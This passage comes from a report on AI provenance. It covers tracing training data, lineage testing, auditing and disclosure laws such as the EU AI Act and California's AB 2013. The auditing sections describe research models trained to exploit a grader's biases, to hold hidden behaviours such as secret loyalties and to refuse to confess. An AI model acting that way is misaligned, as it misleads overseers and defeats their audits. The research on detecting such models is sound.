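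Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find one in a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that the wolf preference almost vanished, with mentions falling to 12.9 per cent, when they removed the standing instructions that the student had seen during training. This sensitivity to instructions is a good reason not to expect every trait to spread.

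Statistical methods can find some signals that a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number came first in an answer. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. An auditor who knew what the unbiased model normally writes could look for such a shift in frequencies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait without the numbers, by comparing the student's weights with those of the base model. Both methods require the auditor to know the model's lineage first.

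### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much access auditors need to find a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model, much like the one Lindsey and colleagues examined, to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

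The training data included documents about the grading system's biases, so a team that found them could read about the source of the behaviour. Teams with access to the weights could use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that the model's answers did not reveal. The three successful teams had both kinds of access, so their success does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

A larger experiment gives a better idea of what access to a model's weights adds to prompting. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each version not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

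With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool had a second model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, which raised the figure to 58.0 per cent without access to the suspect model's weights. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. In one group of models, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. However, one of these tools, which was meant to steer the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

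Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The passage-writing tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents that described it, but helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations. An auditor who knows how developers trained a model can therefore choose better tools and judge how much it means if she finds nothing.

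This matters for Anthropic's contest too, because its model had learned partly from documents, which made the objective easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues never gave their agent the training data, so their results do not show how much searching it would have helped. The results do suggest that a buyer who asks a developer for only the weights may gain less than she expects.

### Which training data led to this answer?

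If the triage tool gives dangerous advice, the company may want to find out which training notes were responsible. Under a counterfactual definition, a note was responsible if the advice would have been different without it. The direct test is to retrain the tool without that note, but this is far too expensive to do for every note.

An *influence estimate* tries to predict the result without retraining. For a training example z and an input x, a standard formula is

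change in output if z were missing ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the total error curves, and so how firmly the other examples hold the weights in place. ∇f(x) measures how the output changes with each weight.

Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts the average waiting time of 1,000 past patients, which is 30 minutes. One of them waited 130 minutes. If the error is half the squared gap, then H is 1 and ∇L(z) is 30 − 130 = −100. The formula gives a change of −100/1,000, or −0.1 minutes, when that patient is removed. Recalculating the average without the patient gives 29.9 minutes, which matches the estimate.

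H would have 5,569² entries, about 31 million, for the bank's network, and 64 billion billion for a model with 8 billion weights. At that larger size, researchers have to use approximations, and they still need a gradient for every training example they want to compare. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, call influence estimates intractable for datasets of trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace looks for matching text instead. It covers the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest model, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. When the model writes an answer, the system:

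1. finds the longest passages that also appear word for word in the training data;
2. keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each passage;
4. ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the system keeps a sorted index of the training text, with an entry for every position where a passage could begin. As when looking up a word in a dictionary, each step can rule out half the remaining entries, so about 42 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion. Finding the passages and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

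In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and a user could open web pages containing those words and judge whether the pages were reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently.

Rewording can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on very short snippets, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matching passages, and the true source no longer ranked first.

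Matches may also concentrate in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86 per cent of the matching tokens in its intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in the decisions. The decisions' share is small partly because they are only a few words long. Still, a hospital that traced the word "urgent" would find it in a great many notes, which would not explain why the tool chose it.

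### Testing lineage without a record

Over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, are listed without a parent model, according to a survey cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). If the record of a model's origin is missing or doubtful, researchers can compare models directly.

Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derived model's weights still resemble its parent's. The modelDNA tool measures how similar two models' weights are at the same sampled positions. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original on one measure, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool can also estimate each model's share of a blend. For a blend whose author had published shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, it estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1.

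Such scores mean little without a comparison. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from its rival Alibaba. The figure was persuasive because unrelated models generally scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

Other tests work when the suspect model's weights are secret. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the suspect and its supposed parent the same unpredictable openings and count how often both continue with the same token. They then check whether the suspect matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches unrelated models.

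Teachers sometimes catch copying because two pupils make the same unusual mistake. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply this idea to language models. They pick 40 multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model does not give. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers is probably related to the source model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model descends from another, based on the order of the training data. A model tends to memorise text better when it appears later in training. If a suspect model predicts text better the later it appeared in another model's training, it probably descends from that model. The original developer must have shuffled the data and know the order, but the test then allows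 exact control over the rate of false alarms.

The researchers report these results:

| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights of both models | Found 13 of 13 parents; no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which also compares weights | Weights of both models | Identified every related pair among 210 pairs |
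| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models | Found 80–90% of derived models; 5–10% of its positive verdicts were wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token scores from the source, answers from the suspect | Found 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of the training data, token probabilities from the suspect | In all but six of more than 40 derived models, a chance result this strong had a probability of at most about 1 in 100 million |

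The perfect scores come from small samples. With no false matches in 107 pairs, the true false-match rate could still be almost 3 per cent. Even a low rate can produce mostly false accusations when a developer tests many models. Suppose it checks 100,000 models, of which 1,000 derive from its own. At Zhang and colleagues' error rates, the test would correctly flag 878 models and wrongly flag 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated to the developer's.

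Results also depend on how testers format the prompts. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4 per cent of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. Much of the gap came from comparing a model that received plain text with one that received chat-style prompts. When both received plain text, the older method ranked pairs slightly better overall, though Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

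Similar behaviour doesn't prove that one model descends from another either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also try to defeat these tests, for example by changing the model's answers to a public set of questions.

Comparing weights also cannot show that one model was trained on another's outputs, because the two need not share any weights. If the triage tool had been trained on cases the chatbot had generated, a comparison might reveal that both had the same base model, but not that the tool was trained on those cases. The hospital would depend on the company's record for that information.

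### Identical recipes, different models

Even a perfect record of a model's origin is not enough to predict how the model will behave. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave very differently in use. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect eye disease from photographs and changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices. The networks did about equally well on photographs from kinds of camera in the training data, but their results varied much more on photographs from a kind that was missing from it.

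Language models also vary with the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike and then less alike. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones did not.

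*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same recipe, changing only the random seed. Scores varied about twice as much between runs as the usual error bar implies, because it reflects only the choice of test questions.

The software company would face this problem if it removed archive A's notes and retrained the tool. If the new version scored two points higher, the cause might be the missing notes or just a luckier random seed. The company would need to train the tool several times with the notes and several times without them to find out.

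### Data that nobody can read

Even a record that names every dataset may leave people with far too much to check. Reading OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents at one per second, without stopping, would take about 100 years. Software can find an exact phrase in seconds, but only if the auditor knows which phrase to look for. The Stanford researchers had hashes of known illegal images, but an auditor looking for a planted behaviour would not know its trigger.

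AI models could read much more of the data than people can, and would probably find many openly harmful documents. But they would have little basis for flagging a list of three-digit numbers. For such a list, the record of who or what wrote it is more useful than the numbers themselves.

### Agents that choose their own tools

The triage tool has a fairly stable list of parts, but an *agent*, an AI system that can take actions by itself, may choose new parts while it works. Suppose the company lets the tool look up drug interactions on an outside website through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. An AI bill of materials could list the website, but not what it returned for a particular patient. The list could still be correct even if an attacker had altered the page to give the wrong safe dose.

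Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit. They note that agents can start up when needed, act with delegated authority, call outside tools and disappear when the task is over. To reconstruct what happened, the hospital would have to log each tool call too. Friedman and Leiserson think methods for monitoring such systems are still too new to require everywhere.

### Which of the four questions does provenance answer?

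For the triage tool, a good record would give the hospital these answers:

| Question | Does provenance answer it? | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | No, but it can suggest a cause | A note in archive A resembles the advice; only an experiment can show whether it mattered |
| How does the model work in general? | No | The model's design and training method, but not what its weights compute |
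| Is it reliable? | Partly | Which version the company tested, and which patients the data left out, but not the error rate for those patients |
| How did its developers make it? | Yes, if the record is complete and true | The base model, both archives, and the companies that trained and compressed the model |

The partial answer on reliability is useful because the hospital can use it to decide what to test. If archive A includes very few children, the hospital can try the tool on several hundred past cases involving children and compare its advice with what those patients turned out to need.

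## How much do developers disclose about what their systems are made from?

The hospital can check where the triage tool came from only if someone recorded its origins and is willing to show the record. The software company could do this for its own work, but it built the tool on another developer's base model, and most developers of large models publish little about their training data.

### Scores for thirteen companies

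In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The index has 100 questions, each worth one point: 34 about what went into the model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. Two researchers independently judged each answer, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time and settling disagreements by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or add information.

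The average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. On average, the companies disclosed far more about their rules for users than about their data:

| Topic | What the questions cover | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size, languages and subjects of the data, and whether outsiders can examine or recreate it | 15% |
| Compute | Computing power, hardware and energy used in training | 26% |
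| Data acquisition | The largest sources of each kind of data, and how the company obtained them | 31% |
| Model information | The model's design, and the models it derives from | 38% |
| Acceptable use policy | What users may and may not do, and how the company enforces this | 69% |

Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero on data properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Seven disclosed which other models theirs were derived from, which a buyer would need to know before checking for inherited faults.

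No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. This matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. If some of the hospital's 500 test notes had slipped into the training set, the triage tool's accuracy figure would be too high, and nobody could tell from the figure alone.

Developers that publish their models' weights can still disclose little about their data, as Mozilla also found. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published weights, yet each earned only one of the five points for data properties, which was for stating the data's total size. When a developer keeps both the weights and the data secret, outside researchers can't study how the model works or trace what went into it.

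The index gives points for disclosing information, whether or not anyone has verified it. Several of its questions cover only the five largest sources of a particular kind of data, so a company could earn those points without mentioning archive A if it was the sixth-largest source.

### Has disclosure got worse?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The last two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed most of the test for 2025. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Some of the companies were different too. Every company wrote its own report for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six companies from public information. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high, partly because they used the reports to release new information.

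Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and some withdrew information. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure the following year. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. So disclosure probably did decline, but the index can't show by how much.

Disclosure about training data was poor from the start. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers averaged 20 per cent on the questions about data. The 2025 figure of 15 per cent doesn't suggest any improvement, but it doesn't prove a decline either, because the questions were different.

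### Gaps in public repositories

Thousands of smaller developers share models and datasets on sites such as Hugging Face, where documentation is also patchy. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but often left out the model's limitations and how they had evaluated it.

The licence attached to a dataset may be missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. On popular hosting sites, over 70 per cent of the licences were missing, and the error rate was over 50 per cent. The sites often listed a licence as more permissive than the creator had intended. A program that used licence information from such a site to fill in an AI bill of materials would copy these errors.

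In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) generated from Hugging Face repositories. Every required field was present, but the fields for limitations, responsible use and meaningful descriptions were often weak or missing, as was information from model cards. A check for the required fields alone would pass all of these AIBOMs, including those that gave a buyer almost no information about the model's weaknesses. A tool that generates AIBOMs can only collect what developers have written down.

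### What the EU requires

The law now requires some disclosure, but different readers get different documents:

| Duty | Who must comply | Who can see the result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Regulators | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Documentation of general-purpose models under the same Act | Most developers of such models | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | Since August 2025 |
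| Public summary of training content under the same Act | All developers of such models | Everyone | Since August 2025 for new models; from August 2027 for older ones |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available in the state | Everyone | Since January 2026 |

Annex IV comes closest to what the hospital needs. As Friedman and Leiserson summarise it, the provider must describe the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. The description doesn't have to take the form of an AIBOM. The Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the software company will have to write this description. But the description is meant for regulators, so the hospital will have to obtain its own copy by contract.

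Developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must also give information to companies that build on those models. The Act exempts many freely licensed models from this duty, so the triage tool's downloadable base model may be exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* applies the public summary requirement to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including freely licensed ones.

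The template for the summary is six pages long, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says developers must explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-out requests and removed illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can say less about data they licensed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A newspaper could use it to find out whether a developer had probably scraped its website, but a hospital that wanted to trace one clinic's notes would need a much more detailed record.

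Compliance has been incomplete. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Five days later, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 summaries and believed another 20 models should have had one, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The 20 exclude older models, which have until 2027 to comply.

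The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some were about safety. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The requests may lead to more summaries, but those summaries won't necessarily be accurate. WilmerHale says the Commission does not plan to audit the underlying content, though it can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific panel.

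### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources and owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain personal data or protected works. Developers don't have to publish model weights or the data itself. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that the law has no enforcement provision, so it depends on the state's attorney general bringing cases under a general law against unfair competition.

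Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described the AI industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

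xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. This weakens xAI's claim that nobody can comply without giving away secrets, but it may also mean that the law requires very little. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, but the law does not require a list of individual works that she could search.

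*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. The comparison is fair, but a food company that has to recall a product also needs the batch number. The law doesn't require developers to keep the equivalent for AI, a record of which version of a dataset went into which version of a model.

### The case for secrecy

Many companies decline to answer. Anthropic left 27 of the index's 100 questions unanswered, each time using the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 questions, and Google on 30, though Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals.

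One reason for a developer to withhold this information is that competitors could work out its methods by combining figures on computing power with the model's size and a summary of its data. This is plausible for the exact mixture of data, which a developer may have spent a lot of money finding. Naming a public dataset seems less likely to give away much. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, including the sources of its licensed data, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total, and a developer that spends far more has more to lose from being copied.

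Copyright is another reason developers withhold this information, though they have less incentive to mention it. Listing their sources makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and Wan and colleagues think that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The risk of being sued doesn't justify withholding the information, since one purpose of the EU's summaries is to help copyright holders. Still, a developer that has done nothing unlawful can reasonably worry about the cost of defending itself.

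Google also warns that attackers who know where its data comes from could poison those sources. Experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that the threat is real. But attackers can already guess that developers scrape large public websites. Disclosing the sources after training can't help anyone poison that model, although it could help them poison the next one if the developer reuses those sources. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding problems. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public learned about the abuse images in LAION-5B only because outside researchers could examine it.

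Finally, documentation takes time. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted, one declined because its team was too busy to write a report. Reconstructing the history of an old model may be laborious or impossible. It takes much less work to make the record during training, as AIBoMGen does, and to state which facts are unknown.

### Agreed fields and buyers who insist on them

Because the G7's list is voluntary and too vague in places to serve as a baseline, Friedman and Leiserson propose working on supply and demand at the same time.

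On the supply side, a neutral non-profit organisation would bring together developers, buyers, security specialists and government agencies to agree on a minimum set of fields. On the demand side, governments and companies would write requirements into their contracts, and could start before anyone had agreed on a format. The contracts would first require suppliers to keep an inventory of their models, datasets and software, and to be able to tell customers whether a newly discovered problem affected them.

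Requiring companies to account for the components they use has precedents. The payment card industry requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of their software components, without prescribing its form. A US federal law requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

Friedman and Leiserson think either approach could fail on its own. If experts draw up a list of fields but no buyer demands them, developers may dismiss the list as an academic exercise and not take part. Without a deadline, the discussions could also drag on while AI systems keep changing.

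If buyers demand AIBOMs before anyone has agreed what they contain, each buyer may ask for something different. Ten suppliers that each sell to the same 40 hospitals could have to prepare 400 different records. A common format would let each supplier prepare one record and send it to every hospital. Without one, the hospitals would also struggle to compare records from different suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson expect that companies facing such inconsistent demands would fight the requirement altogether.

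If buyers instead required suppliers only to keep internal records, a hospital that learned that archive A had been withdrawn would have to write to every supplier and wait for answers. It would also have to trust each supplier's word that its records were good enough.

Friedman and Leiserson therefore want a fixed timetable that ends with a requirement for full AIBOMs, so that companies have a reason to join the discussions. Their draft legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 to update the rules for government purchases, almost two years in total. The simpler duty to keep an inventory would therefore matter a good deal in the meantime.

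The index offers some support for relying on buyers to press for disclosure. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risks. The group is small, though, and Amazon, which they also classify as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

A single hospital has little influence over the developer of a base model, but it can press the software company to choose a better-documented model if there is one. A government that buys for many hospitals could apply the same pressure much more effectively.

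Buyers don't always need to see the data. Friedman and Leiserson describe a European company that wants to avoid AI systems built on data collected without privacy protections. It could ask the supplier for an attestation that the data met the company's conditions, or for a certificate from an independent assessor. The supplier would keep its sources secret, and a false statement could expose it to legal action. This answers the objection about trade secrets well, at least for buyers who know what to ask.

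An attestation is less useful against problems that nobody has thought of. A promise that a dataset came from public web pages would have been true of LAION-5B but would not have revealed the abuse images. Someone outside the company has to be able to search the data to find such problems, and an auditor could do this under a duty of confidentiality. But at most two of the thirteen companies in the index earned the point for giving a third party direct access to their training data.
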